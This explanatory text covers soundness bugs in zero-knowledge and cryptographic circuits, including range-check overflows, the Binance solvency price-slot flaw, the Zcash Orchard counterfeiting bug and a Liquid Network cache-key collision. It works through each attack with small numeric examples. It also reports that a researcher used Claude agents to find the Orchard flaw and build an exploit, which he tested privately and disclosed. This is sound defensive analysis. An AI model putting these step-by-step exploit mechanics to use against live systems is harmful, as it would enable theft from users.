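Take the threshold circuit from the previous section, in the field of 101, and suppose the designer replaces the 4-bit check on each counter with a 5-bit comparison, c < 16. It looks equivalent:

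| Counter c | c + 32 − 16 in the field | Top bit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 0 | accepted |
| 20 | 36 | 1 | refused |
| 86 | 1 | 0 | accepted |

The last line is the value that reduced a total of 36 to 16. The comparison accepts 0 to 15, as intended, but also 85 to 100, which act as negative numbers. The usual fix, which Zokyo's *Mismatching Bit Lengths* recommends, is to check the bit length of both inputs with a separate circuit before comparing them.

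0xPARC reports that in Dark Forest an attacker could have used large numbers to pass the range check from outside the range, though it does not describe a player doing so. The circuit it prints seems less exposed than this suggests, because it makes two comparisons, one for each end of the range, and requires a particular answer from both. Suppose the comparisons are 4-bit and the range is −5 to 5, and let x be the player's number plus 5. The check at the lower end forces x + 16 to lie between 16 and 31, so x is between 0 and 15. The check at the upper end forces 26 − x to lie between 16 and 31, so x is at most 10. Together they limit x to the intended range of 0 to 10. So when the bound is a small constant, the missing check on the input's bit length appears to do no harm. A one-sided comparison such as c < 16 would not have this protection.

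That habit did cause trouble in Scroll, a blockchain project that proves the execution of Ethereum programs. Its less-than circuit represented the difference between two numbers as bytes without checking that each byte was between 0 and 255. The circuit's developers had left that check to whoever used the circuit, but developers elsewhere in the project assumed the circuit already did it. The fix added the check to the circuit.

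A circuit in circom-pairing, a library for verifying signatures, made ten comparisons to confirm that its inputs were below a prime but never used the results, so an input that failed could still get an accepted proof. Veridise found the bug, and the fix requires the ten results to sum to 10. A threshold circuit that checks chip signatures would rely on a library of this type, and its developers might never read the library's code.

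### How the 2024 survey gathered its cases

Chaliasos and colleagues looked for such faults systematically. They read 107 audit reports on systems that use SNARKs and took only the critical and high-impact findings. They added vulnerability disclosures and security bugs from the public trackers of popular projects, covering 2018 to 2024. The three sources gave very different pictures of where faults occur:

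| Source | Circuit | Compiler | Proof system | Surrounding software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 86 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 101 |
| Disclosures | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Bug trackers | 3 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 24 |
| All | 99 | 6 | 23 | 13 | 141 |

Circuits account for 85% of the faults in audit reports but only 3 of the 24 in the bug trackers. Much of this difference probably arises because clients hire auditors to read their circuits, while the trackers belong largely to shared tools such as compilers and proof libraries. According to the survey, its reliance on public reports may favor commonly detected faults.

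The share of faults that broke soundness, 88%, has a similar problem. Auditors tend to rate a fault that lets someone steal money as more serious than one that turns away an honest user, so a collection limited to serious findings will underrepresent completeness faults. The most robust figure is the 96% of circuit faults that left the circuit under-constrained. Even if the survey missed several times as many completeness faults as it found, most circuit faults would still be under-constrained. The paper counts 94 circuit faults that broke soundness in a table and 95 in the text, a difference too small to matter here.

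The causes varied more than the effect. The largest group, 34 of the 99, came from translating the intended logic into equations incorrectly, for instance by simplifying a rule to save constraints and losing a corner case. Another 14 were values assigned but not constrained, as in Tornado Cash, and 9 came from reusing a sound component unsafely, as in circom-pairing. Errors in field arithmetic, including totals that wrap, caused only 8. Satisfying the no-wrap condition would therefore prevent only a fairly small share of the bugs found in practice.

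Of the 107 audit reports, 75 (70%) described a serious fault specific to SNARKs. This does not mean 70% of the systems in use are unsound, since many audits take place before release and clients usually fix what the auditors report. The survey cannot measure how many faults auditors missed, which matters more to a regulator deciding whether to trust an audited circuit. Auditors used tools made for finding SNARK faults in only five of those 75 audits, and general testing tools, which rarely catch soundness faults, in ten. A 2026 study extends the survey's data to measure how many known faults six automated tools can catch.

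## Exchange solvency proofs: a prover who wants the total to look smaller

Tornado Cash and PIVX were exposed to people who wanted to take out more money than they had put in. A chip owner would want a total to look smaller than it is, and so does a failing cryptocurrency exchange. An exchange holds customers' coins much as a bank holds deposits, so one that has secretly lost money can keep operating until customers try to withdraw more than it has left. Mt. Gox, once the largest exchange, collapsed after losing more than $450 million of its customers' assets.

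Several large exchanges now publish solvency proofs. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) describes a process in which the exchange publishes a commitment to all its customers' balances, proves that they add up to at most some figure X, and then shows that it owns assets worth at least X. The first two steps make up a proof of liabilities, which would be nearly a threshold proof if chips replaced customers and the legal limit replaced X. The exchange can also cheat on the third step, for instance by borrowing coins shortly before the audit, but a chip owner has no equivalent option because the law sets the limit.

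### A tree that adds up balances

Greg Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, proposed the first such scheme in 2013, according to CITP's *Provisions*. Mohamed and Karame credit it to him and Peter Todd. The exchange places each customer's balance at the bottom of a Merkle tree. Each node above stores a hash and the sum of the two balances below it, so the root holds the total debt, which the exchange publishes.

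Suppose Ana has 12 coins, Ben 10, Cara 9 and Dan 5. The node above Ana and Ben holds 22, the node above Cara and Dan holds 14, and the root holds 36. To check her balance, Ana asks the exchange for Ben's node and for the node above Cara and Dan. She adds 12, 10 and 14 to get 36, recomputes the hashes and compares the result with the published root.

The original design had a flaw. Each node's hash covered the sum and the hashes of the two nodes below, but not the two balances that went into the sum. Ana receives Ben's hash, but she can't open it because she doesn't know his customer details, so she has to take the exchange's word for his balance. The exchange can therefore give each customer a different story:

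| Customer | Balance | Neighbour's balance, as shown | Sum for the pair | Other pair's sum, as shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Ben | 10 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Cara | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Dan | 5 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 12 |

All four customers do the arithmetic correctly and get the published root. The exchange owes 36 coins but appears to owe only 12, the size of its largest account. Ana and Ben would have to compare what the exchange told them to notice the discrepancy.

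The fix is to hash the two balances separately along with the two hashes. Ana's version of the node then contains 12 and 0 while Ben's contains 2 and 10, so the two versions cannot have the same hash. *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) shows the tree with the weak hash and criticises only its lack of privacy. A slide deck by Falzon, El Khiyaoui and colleagues lists the original scheme as insecure and dates the corrected version to 2018.

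### Negative balances

In a repaired tree, the exchange can still invent customers. Giving one a positive balance only adds to the exchange's reported debt, but a balance of −20 cancels 20 coins that it owes to real customers.

Suppose the exchange has only 16 coins left. It doubles the tree and fills the new half with invented accounts that add up to −20, so the root holds 36 − 20 = 16. Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan find their balances correctly recorded. In Maxwell's tree they would also see that the other half holds −20, and anyone who looked at that number would know something was wrong.

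They can see it only because the tree reveals Ben's exact balance to Ana and the exchange's total debt to everyone. Exchanges cited these privacy risks as a reason for not publishing proofs, and relied on auditors instead. Hiding the sums to protect privacy also hides the −20, so the proof itself has to show that no balance is negative.

### How Provisions rules them out

In Provisions, a scheme from Dagher and colleagues, the exchange publishes a list of commitments instead of the tree. Anyone can add these up into a commitment to the total debt. The exchange commits to each balance bit by bit, with a 51-bit range check. Fifty-one bits are enough for any balance up to Bitcoin's supply cap of 21 million coins of 100 million units each.

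The sealed values wrap at a number close to 2²⁵⁶. If every balance is below 2⁵¹, the total cannot reach that number unless the exchange has about 2²⁰⁵ accounts. The threshold circuit has the same no-wrap condition, with counters in place of balances. The paper's soundness theorem therefore guarantees that the sealed total equals the sum of the balances in ordinary whole-number arithmetic. An exchange can still add invented customers, but they can only make its debts look larger.

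To compare its debts with its assets, an exchange with a surplus also commits to that surplus, the assets minus the debts, and applies the same range check to it. The surplus corresponds to d = T − S in the threshold circuit. Most of the proof's size comes from the 51 sealed bits per customer. For 2 million customers, the paper's prototype took a few hours on one server and produced a proof of less than 20 gigabytes.

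Designers have since made the proofs much smaller, but they have kept the range check. Summa, an open-source toolkit for exchanges, includes one to prevent overflow when balances are added, according to its *Merkle Sum Tree Inclusion*. The security firm OtterSec proves the sum and non-negativity separately, and its *PoRv2* (2025) explains that the non-negativity proof keeps accounts with negative balances from distorting the sum. Many exchanges lend coins, so OtterSec's circuit lets a customer's balance in one coin be negative as long as the whole account is worth more than zero dollars. The circuit therefore depends on coin prices as well as balances, and in Binance's version an exchange could have falsified a price.

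### Faults in deployed schemes

*Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges* (Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji, 2022) reports that several high-profile exchanges implemented proofs of liabilities incorrectly before exchanges adopted zero-knowledge proofs. Some used SHA-1, a hash function that cryptographers had already broken, or shortened their hashes to 8 bytes. With 8 bytes, a computer needs only about 4 billion attempts to find two records with the same hash, and the exchange could then show each record to a different customer.

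Others fed the wrong data into the tree or misused the public bulletin board, where every customer should see the same root. Some did not make customer identifiers unique, so an exchange could point two customers with equal balances to one entry and count the debt once. Provisions prevents this by including a hash of the customer's username in each entry.

Binance, one of the largest exchanges, published a Merkle tree of balances in November 2022, after the collapse of its rival FTX, and added zero-knowledge proofs on 10 February 2023. Binance announced that customers could now check that every account had a non-negative net balance. For each coin, the circuit records a customer's equity (what the customer holds) and debt (what the customer has borrowed). It converts both to dollars and requires that the account's total debt not exceed its total equity. Binance's code repository, *zkmerkle-proof-of-solvency*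 (2023), shows that the exchange publishes each coin's total equity, total debt and price. The exchange appears to owe its customers less when they appear to have borrowed more.

Four days after the release, researchers at the security firm Hacken found a way around the debt rule. Ciattaglia, Barwikowski and colleagues (2023), in *Binance zk-SNARKs Proof of Solvency*, explain that the circuit handled customers in batches of 864, with a separate proof for each batch. Each batch passed its running totals to the next in the form of a hash. For each coin, the circuit first packed three values into one number:

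equity × 2¹²⁸ + debt × 2⁶⁴ + price.

Each value has a 64-bit slot in the packed number. The circuit checked that equity and debt fit in their slots but did not check the price. A debt of 2 with a price of 3 therefore gives the same packed number as a debt of 1 with a price of 2⁶⁴ + 3.

The effect is easier to follow with slots of two decimal digits. Equity of 50, debt of 2 and a price of $3 pack into 500,203, and so do equity of 50, debt of 1 and a price of $103. A dishonest exchange could start a batch by unpacking the number the second way, then add an invented customer who holds one of these coins, supposedly worth $103, and has borrowed 100 coins worth $1 each. The circuit accepts the account because $100 is less than $103. At the end of the batch the totals pack into 510,203, which the next batch unpacks as equity of 51, debt of 2 and a price of $3.

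The published price is normal again, and the exchange appears to owe its customers 100 fewer dollar coins. With the real 64-bit slots, a single coin could have covered almost any debt. Hacken proposed adding the missing range check on the price, and Binance merged the fix. Ciattaglia and colleagues do not allege that Binance used the fault, but they conclude that nobody can show that any proof made before the fix was valid.

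They also found that the total for a coin could overflow its slot even when every customer's figure was in range. Two customers with debts of 2⁶³ each bring the total debt to 2⁶⁴, which the packed number records as a debt of 0 and one extra unit of equity. They rated this as less serious because an exchange gains nothing from erasing debt that would have made it look better. Binance fixed this too.

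Both of these documented overflows occurred in a live solvency circuit when a value exceeded a 64-bit slot, far below the circuit's 254-bit prime. There seems to be no public report of a live solvency proof whose total wrapped around the prime.

A threshold circuit could easily repeat the second fault in a form that helps the prover. Suppose a designer packs a company's totals for training and for serving customers into one number, with training in the lower 64 bits and both counted in millions of operations. Those 64 bits can hold about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company had used 2 × 10²⁵ on training, twice the European threshold, the training total would overflow, and the next batch would start from a total of about 1.6 × 10²⁴. To prevent this, the circuit has to range-check the totals after each batch as well as the individual readings.

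In May 2024 Enrico Bottazzi of the research group Privacy Scaling Explorations criticized the rule that Binance's proof enforces. He pointed out that an exchange could invent a customer who holds a large amount of some rarely traded coin and has borrowed bitcoin against it. The account would pass because its net value is positive, and the exchange would appear to owe less bitcoin. If real customers then withdrew their bitcoin, the exchange might be unable to sell the other coin to pay them. ForkLog's *Expert Identifies Vulnerability in Binance's Reserve Audit Mechanism* (2024) reports that Binance had already proposed recording which coins each customer had pledged as collateral, and the repository now includes fields for this.

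The circuit enforced the rule its designers had written, so no constraint was missing. A similar trick would work against a compute rule that let a company subtract exempt work from its total. The company could inflate the exempt figure, and every range check would still pass.

### Customers as a check on the total

A proof of liabilities cannot show that the exchange included every customer. It relies on customers to check that their own balances appear in the tree. If the exchange drops Ben or records his balance as 0, Ben can find out.

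Dagher and colleagues calculate the chance that customers who check their own entries will miss the fraud. If an exchange has U customers and falsifies F accounts, and A randomly chosen customers check their entries, the probability that nobody notices is at most about (1 − F/U)ᴬ. With a million customers, 10,000 false entries and 500 people checking, that is less than 1%. However, the exchange may need far fewer false entries. If it zeroes only its ten largest accounts, the probability of escaping is about 99.5%, although the owners of large accounts are probably more likely to check than others.

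The calculation also assumes that the exchange cannot predict who will check. At Binance, customers had to download their files from the exchange's own website, so the exchange could see who did. Customers also could not confirm that everyone received the same root. *Independent Security Analysis Report for Binance* (Ciattaglia, Barwikowski and colleagues, 2023) lists both problems as accepted and the two overflows as fixed. Electisec (2024), which audited Summa, suggests a lottery that pays randomly chosen customers who check.

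Some customers may prefer not to check their balances. Mohamed and Karame describe a deal in which an insolvent exchange records Ana's balance as 0 and promises that she can withdraw before everyone else. She takes little risk, since she can change her mind at any time, check her balance and complain as if she were a victim. They propose requiring the customer's signature on every change to a balance, and a proof to auditors that the signatures exist. Exchange proofs would then resemble a threshold proof, in which every chip signs its counter.

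Signatures would also help settle disputes. Under Provisions, a customer who finds a wrong balance has no cryptographic evidence of it, and a customer with a grudge can make a false complaint. Exchange customers mostly log in with passwords because they do not want to manage keys. Chips could hold keys, so a signed reading that contradicted the company's proof would be strong evidence.

But someone outside the company would first need the chip's reading, and no outsider knows what it should be in the way that Ben knows his balance. No customer loses money if the company replaces the reading with 0, either. If the constraint that ties the signature to the sum were missing, nobody would be in a position to complain.

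Customers would have missed the Binance fault even if all of them had checked their balances, because the false entries would have belonged to invented people and the real balances would have been correct. These checks guard against omitted and understated accounts, but only the circuit can prevent negative ones. For a regulator, the register of chips would partly guard against omission and understatement.

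## Zcash Orchard, 2022–2026: one missing constraint, undetected for four years

An exchange customer knows at least one number in the hidden total, his own balance, but Zcash users cannot tell from their own coins whether someone else has created false ones in a hidden pool. Only the circuit prevents such counterfeiting. Orchard, the newest pool at the time, opened on 31 May 2022 with one constraint missing. When a researcher found the gap four years later, the pool held about 4.5 million ZEC (Zcash's currency), roughly 27% of the total supply, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Zcash (ZEC) Ecosystem Approves Ironwood Upgrade Consensus Rules* (2026).

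### What the circuit has to establish

On Bitcoin every amount is public, so anyone can add up the coins and check that nobody has spent one twice. In Orchard, money is held in notes, which are hidden records of an amount and an address. The network stores only a commitment to each note, in a Merkle tree like Tornado Cash's. To spend a note, the owner publishes a proof and a nullifier, a number that marks the note as spent without revealing which note it is. The network's computers have no access to amounts or names, so they check the proof and reject any nullifier that has already been used.

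The proof therefore has to show that the note is in the tree, that the amounts balance, that the spender has the right to spend it, and that the nullifier is the only one the note can have. PIVX lost the last of these properties when one coin could have several serial numbers. In Orchard it rests on a chain of three equations, which BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) sets out:

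1. The nullifier comes from the note and a secret nullifier key, nk.
2. A viewing key, ivk, is a commitment to nk and to ak, the public key that checks the spender's signature.
3. The note's address consists of two points on an elliptic curve, g and pk, with pk = [ivk]g.

The square brackets mean repeated addition, so [3]g is g + g + g. On the curves that cryptographers use, computing [k]g is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover k from the result.

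A dishonest spender can invent an nk and satisfy the first two equations by recomputing ivk and the nullifier from it. Only the third equation ties these values to the note, because the note fixes both points of the address. Exactly one ivk satisfies it, and finding a second nk that gives the same ivk is infeasible. If the circuit doesn't enforce the third equation, the spender can compute a different nullifier for the same note from each invented nk.

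### A loop with its own copy of the point

Orchard's proofs use Halo 2, a proof system in which the circuit is a large table. The prover fills in the cells, and the constraints define how the cells must relate. To require two cells in distant parts of the table to hold the same value, the designer adds a copy constraint.

To compute [k]g, the circuit goes through the binary digits of k row by row, doubling a running total and adding g where needed. The auditing firm QuillAudits describes a first and last stage that each handle a few digits with an addition formula covering every special case, and a long middle stage that uses a faster formula that does not. Each row of the middle stage needs the coordinates of g, so the prover writes them in each row.

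The code for this multiplication is in halo2_gadgets, a library of reusable circuit parts. Its programmers wrote the coordinates with `assign_advice`, which puts a value in a cell without adding a constraint, rather than `copy_advice`, which also adds a copy constraint. A separate constraint required every row of the loop to hold the same point, so a prover could not switch points halfway through, but no constraint required that point to be g.

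As in Tornado Cash, a value was assigned but not constrained. The faulty line in Tornado Cash left the hash output with no constraint at all, but an auditor looking for a constraint on the loop's point in Orchard would have found one, which may help explain why the gap lasted so long. OSV's *CVE-2026-54496* (2026), the flaw's entry in a software vulnerability database, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

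### Why the equation still balanced

The Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), which maintains much of Zcash's code, led the repair. According to its post *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, the circuit should have computed [k]g but instead computed [a]g + [b]B, where B is any point the prover chooses. The numbers a and b are the parts of k that the outer stages and the middle loop handle, respectively, so a + b = k. An honest prover sets B to g and gets the right answer.

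Multiplication modulo 101 can stand in for multiplication on the curve. Let g be 3 and the true ivk be 27, so pk is 81. In binary, 27 is 11011, or 16 + 8 + 2 + 1. Suppose the first and last digits use the real g and the three middle digits use the loop's copy of g. For 27, the outer digits are worth 17 and the middle ones 10. For a false key of 21, or 10101, the outer digits are still worth 17, but the middle ones are worth 4.

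| Key | Point in the loop | Outer digits | Middle digits | Result | Matches pk = 81? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (true) | 3 | 17 × 3 = 51 | 10 × 3 = 30 | 81 | yes |
| 21 (false) | 3 | 17 × 3 = 51 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 63 | no |
| 21 (false) | 58 | 17 × 3 = 51 | 4 × 58 = 232, which wraps to 30 | 81 | yes |

The dishonest prover needs the middle digits to contribute 30, so it solves 4 × B = 30 in the field and gets B = 58. All three middle rows hold 58, which satisfies the constraint between rows.

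In this small example anyone could find the true key by dividing 81 by 3. On a real curve nobody can divide one point by another, but the dishonest prover can find B by dividing by b, an ordinary number that the prover knows. Exploiting the fault therefore did not require breaking the curve's cryptography.

### From a false key to a second spend

A dishonest owner could invent an nk, compute the ivk and nullifier from it, and choose B so that the false ivk matched the note's address. Repeating this with another nk would give a second nullifier for the same note. The network would accept both because each nullifier was new and had a valid proof. By paying the same 1 ZEC note to himself twice, the owner would get 2 ZEC in new, spendable notes.

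The fault also allowed theft. OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), the developers' advisory, explains that a thief could replace ak with his own key in the same way and sign for someone else's note. He would first have to know the note's contents, for example by breaking into the software wallet of a user who kept the spending keys on a separate hardware device. The victim would find the money gone but might not be able to tell whether the thief had used this fault or a stolen key.

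A threshold circuit would need the same kind of multiplication to check chip signatures. In a Schnorr signature, a common type, the check is [s]G = R + [e]K, where s and R make up the signature, G is a fixed point, K is the chip's public key and e is a hash of the signed message. If the loop that computes [e]K left a point unconstrained, the owner could write a counter of zero into the message, compute the new e, and choose the point that balances the equation, all without the chip signing anything.

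The repair was a small change to the first row of the loop, where the software now copies the point's two coordinates from the cells that hold g, with a copy constraint on each. The existing constraint between rows then ensures that the remaining rows use the same point. The advisory recommends that other projects check every place where they use `assign_advice` for a value that should equal a known one. ZODL also shared details of the flaw with the maintainers of other protocols that had deployed Orchard's technology.

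### Discovery and emergency repair

Shielded Labs, an organisation that works on Zcash, hired the security researcher Taylor Hornby in April 2026 to find flaws before thieves did. Hornby turned to the Orchard circuit shortly after Anthropic released the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and he found the flaw the next day (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026, *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*).

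Cryptocurrency & Blockchain News' *How One Guy Used Claude Code to Discover a Billion-Dollar Bug* (2026) reports that Hornby had built an auditing program in which several AI agents checked the Halo 2 code and the Orchard circuit for soundness and privacy faults. At about 6 p.m. one agent flagged a way to spend notes twice. Hornby then used Claude to write a working exploit, first against a similar circuit and then against the real one. This took about six hours, and the model needed only a few hints.

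Hornby ran the exploit on his own computer, on a private test network with the same rules as the public one. It doubled a note's value repeatedly until the test wallet held more than 10 million ZEC, over twice the amount in the whole Orchard pool. Starting from a single coin, this takes 24 doublings. He never sent these transactions to the public network, but Wilcox and his co-authors state that the same tool would have worked there.

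According to BlockSec, earlier audits of the circuit with older AI models missed the flaw. This suggests the new model made a difference, but the comparison was not controlled, because the instructions and the auditing program may also have changed. Hornby also knew Zcash well and chose where the agents should look.

Published accounts put the repair on 1, 2 or 3 June, mostly because of time zones. In US Eastern time, the advisory and ZODL's post give this sequence:

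| US Eastern time, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 May, 1:53 a.m. | Hornby reports the flaw to ZODL's engineers (11:53 p.m. on 29 May in Mountain Time) |
| 30 May | The engineers confirm it and find a way to repair it |
| 31 May, evening | ZODL begins to warn miners and exchanges privately |
| 1 June, around midnight | The network stops accepting Orchard transactions |
| 3 June, 12:05 a.m. | The corrected circuit takes effect and Orchard reopens |

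The emergency ended at 10:05 p.m. Mountain Time on 2 June, a moment Shielded Labs dates to 2 June and ZODL to 3 June. The first step came late on 1 June in the United States, when it was already 2 June in Europe.

ZODL carried out the repair in two steps because publishing the corrected code would have shown attackers where to look. The first step tightened the network's rules to block every Orchard transaction, which revealed little. The first attempt to do this failed. The second step changed the circuit. Nodes check proofs against a verifying key, a short summary of the circuit, so every node had to switch to a new key at the same time. Some wallets and public explorers were still following the old version of the chain after the upgrade. If a regulator were the only party checking compute proofs, it could change the key without that coordination.

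Shielded Labs published its account on 4 June, and the price of ZEC fell by over 50%, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability*.

### Whether anyone used it first

ZODL and the advisory report no evidence that anyone exploited the fault, but a false nullifier is indistinguishable from an honest one. Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that cryptography alone cannot determine whether anyone used the fault before the repair. The corrected software still checks proofs made before the upgrade against the old verifying key, which is labeled insecure in the code, so a counterfeit from 2023 would remain valid in the chain's history.

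The advisory mentions one indirect method, looking for transactions that split a note into copies and then combine them. The developers consider it inconclusive because ordinary users also split and combine notes.

Wilcox and his co-authors think exploitation unlikely, for three reasons:

- the flaw had escaped years of scrutiny by many of the world's best cryptographers;
- Hornby is highly skilled, had the latest AI tools and was hired to get there first;
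- developers closed the gap within days of the discovery.

The first reason is the strongest because it covers all four years. *Audits and Historical Issues*, a chapter of notes for programmers who work on the Orchard code, lists four public audit reports, including a 2021 audit by Trail of Bits. But this evidence is selective, because an honest finder would have reported the flaw and a thief would have kept quiet. The years of scrutiny therefore show that honest experts did not find it, which is only a rough guide to what dishonest ones could do. The argument is also weaker because Hornby found a flaw "fast enough to be embarrassing", according to Schneier on Security's *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*.

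Hornby's skill matters only for the period after Shielded Labs hired him in April 2026, when the flaw had been live for nearly four years. The new AI model had been out for a day. It may well have made the flaw easy to find. If so, few attackers would have found it earlier, but that is a version of the first reason. The quick repair covers about three of the 1,462 days of exposure, or 0.2%. It reduced the risk that someone else would find the flaw at the same time, but gave no protection in the years before.

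A better reason, which the three do not give, is that the pool still held about 4.5 million ZEC. A thief with unlimited false coins would have good reason to withdraw as much as possible before someone found and fixed the flaw. Apparently nobody emptied the pool, which makes a very large theft unlikely, but a patient thief who took 1%, about 45,000 ZEC, would hardly have changed its balance. The claim that exploitation was unlikely therefore seems reasonable, but it is more a judgement about attackers than a finding. Wilcox and his co-authors advise users not to rely on it.

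Once the circuit was repaired, a compute regulator could order the company to prove its earlier totals again, using the signed readings it had kept. Zcash's developers cannot require this of their users, because the secrets behind old transactions belong to many anonymous people, and a thief among them would not come forward. For the regulator's order to work, the law would have to require companies to keep their readings, since a company that had cheated would otherwise have a reason to discard them.

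### Turnstile accounting and the new pool

Zcash had one safeguard that did not depend on the circuit, a rule its developers call the turnstile. Amounts inside a pool are hidden, but each transaction reveals the net amount it moves into or out of the pool. The network uses these amounts to keep a running balance for every pool, and it rejects any block that would make a pool's balance negative.

Suppose honest users have put 100 coins into Orchard and a thief has created 20 more inside it. The public balance is 100. If the thief withdraws his 20 first, the balance drops to 80 and nobody notices. The honest users can then withdraw only 80 of their 100 coins before further withdrawals are refused. No more than 100 coins ever leave, so the total supply of ZEC stays within its 21 million limit, but some honest users bear the loss.

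ZODL maintains that the total supply remained safe, while Shielded Labs warned of unlimited counterfeiting. These statements are compatible because ZODL is describing the coins that can leave Orchard, and Shielded Labs the coins inside it. According to the advisory, the turnstile would not detect a thief spending someone else's note, because that adds no coins to the pool.

In its 4 June post, Shielded Labs proposed a new pool, with turnstile accounting on every coin that leaves Orchard, to deal with any counterfeits made before the repair. The pool, named Ironwood, opened on 28 July 2026. The design notes of the Zcash Protocol Developers (2026) describe it as a copy of Orchard with its own note tree and nullifier list. Ironwood runs the corrected Orchard circuit, for which zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* describes a machine-checked proof. Users can still take money out of Orchard, but no new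 money can enter.

Because nothing can be added to Orchard's balance any more, the turnstile would eventually expose a large counterfeit by refusing an honest holder who tried to leave. It cannot refuse anyone until the balance reaches zero. The crypto investment firm Galaxy reported that by 30 July users had moved roughly 410,000 ZEC to Ironwood, with about 3.29 million still in Orchard, so the lack of refusals by that date was not evidence for or against counterfeiting.

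The turnstile also can't distinguish false coins from genuine ones. In a reply to Shielded Labs' post, one forum user pointed out that a thief could move counterfeit coins into the new Ironwood pool before honest holders moved theirs. The turnstile would let them through because Ironwood's total would still be no higher than what had legitimately left other pools. Whoever remained in Orchard would bear any shortage.

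Lost coins weaken the test further. ZODL's *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* predicts that the migration will never reach 100% because some owners have lost their keys. It adds that an incomplete migration does not mean there is extra ZEC, since the turnstile limits what can leave. That is right about the total supply, but it does not show whether anyone used the flaw. Suppose 10 of the 100 coins are lost and a thief has counterfeited 5. The honest users withdraw their 90, the thief withdraws his 5, and Orchard keeps a balance of 5 that looks like lost coins.

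## Liquid Network, 2026: coins created past a range check

Someone counterfeited coins on the Liquid Network and exchanged them for bitcoin within 36 minutes. Nobody can say whether anyone counterfeited coins in Zcash's Orchard pool.

Liquid is a sidechain, a separate blockchain whose coins stand for bitcoin. The company Blockstream built it, and it has run since 2018. According to *Liquid Network* (Sawinyh, 2026), users send bitcoin to a wallet controlled by a group of companies, the Liquid Federation, and receive the same number of L-BTC. They can spend L-BTC on Liquid, which adds a block every minute and keeps amounts secret. To get bitcoin back, a user destroys L-BTC and the Federation pays out the same amount of bitcoin.

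On 6 September 2026 attackers created about 4,000 L-BTC from nothing and withdrew bitcoin worth about $320 million. TRM Labs (2026), which tracks cryptocurrency thefts, ranked this theft as the largest of the year so far, ahead of the April thefts from KelpDAO ($292 million) and Drift ($285 million). Liquid's software skipped a range check that it should have run. Nobody has reported a fault in the mathematics of the range checks themselves.

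### Hidden amounts that add up

Liquid hides amounts with a method called confidential transactions. A transaction spends inputs, which are sums received earlier, and creates outputs, which are the sums it pays. Each output carries a commitment in place of an amount. To make the commitment, the sender multiplies the amount v by one public point on an elliptic curve, multiplies a random number r by another, and adds the results.

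Arithmetic modulo 101 can stand in for the curve again. Let the two public points be 7 and 3, so the commitment to v is 7v + 3r. Ana holds 10 coins with r = 20, which gives 70 + 60 = 130, or 29 after the wrap. She can spend them honestly or dishonestly:

| Transaction | Outputs | r | Commitments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 and 4 | 12 and 8 | 78 and 52 | 130, which wraps to 29 |
| Dishonest | 30 and −20 (81 in the field) | 12 and 8 | 44 and 86 | 130, which wraps to 29 |

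In both cases Ana chooses random numbers that add up to 20. Every node (a computer that checks the network's transactions) can then add the output commitments and compare the sum with the input's 29. This reveals no amounts, because 29 could also be a commitment to 11 coins with r = 85. On a real curve Ana cannot switch from one reading to the other, because that would require a number relating the two public points, which nobody knows.

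The dishonest transaction also balances, because its outputs of −20 and 30 add up to Ana's input of 10. She abandons the output of −20 and keeps 30 coins, 20 more than she had. Narula (2026) gives an example on the scale of the Liquid theft, with an input of 10 and outputs of −4,000 and 4,010.

Liquid prevents this, as Provisions does, by requiring a range proof for every hidden amount. If the upper bound in the example is 31, the 81 has no valid proof. With three or fewer outputs, the total is then at most 93, which also satisfies the no-wrap condition.

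Liquid also carries other assets, including the dollar token USDT, and can hide which asset an output holds. The cryptographic library that Liquid uses therefore includes a further kind of proof about asset types, according to Blockstream's *libsecp256k1-zkp*. For the range check, the node's software needs four things:

- the range proof;
- the commitment to the amount;
- the commitment to the asset;
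- the output's script, a short program that sets the conditions for spending it.

A proof made for one amount, asset and script is not automatically valid for another combination.

### The cache and its missing lengths

Checking a range proof is slow, and a node normally encounters each one twice, first when the transaction arrives and again when a block includes it. Elements, the open-source software that Liquid's nodes run, therefore keeps a cache of the proofs it has found valid. For each one it stores a key, a hash of the data it checked. If a new output's key is already in the cache, the node accepts the proof without checking it.

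This is safe only if two different outputs can never have the same key. Earlier versions of Elements hashed only the proof and the amount commitment. On 3 August 2026 a Blockstream engineer wrote a fix that added the asset and the script. According to CertiK's *Liquid Network Incident Analysis*, the new code joined the four fields end to end and hashed the result, without recording where each field ended.

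Digits are enough to show the problem. Suppose the amount and asset commitments always have one digit, while the proof and the script can have any length:

| Output | Proof | Amount | Asset | Script | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 71 | 4 | 5 | 82 | 714582 |
| Invalid | 714 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 714582 |

The node checks the first output and stores its key. When the second arrives, the node finds the same key and accepts 714 as a proof about amount 5 without checking it. Binance's packed totals were similarly ambiguous because two sets of values gave the same packed number.

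The older key did not have this ambiguity. Only one of its two fields varied in length, so the total length fixed the boundary between them. The August fix corrected one flaw but introduced this one by adding the script, a second field of variable length, so the total length no longer determined where each field ended.

Blockstream's fix, released on 9 September as Elements 23.3.4, puts each field's length in front of it. The valid output above then becomes 2711415282 and the invalid one 3714151812. Bitquery's *Liquid Network hack* reports, from the developers' description of the change, that the release also includes tests for "field-boundary collisions".

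Litecoin, a currency with an optional private mode, had a related failure in March and April 2026. Its node software skipped a re-check when adding blocks (*Litecoin MWEB Security Incident Postmortem*), and an attacker could use a small input to withdraw a much larger amount (CryptoPotato's *Here’s How Litecoin (LTC) Contained a Massive MWEB Exploit*).

### What is established and what is reconstruction

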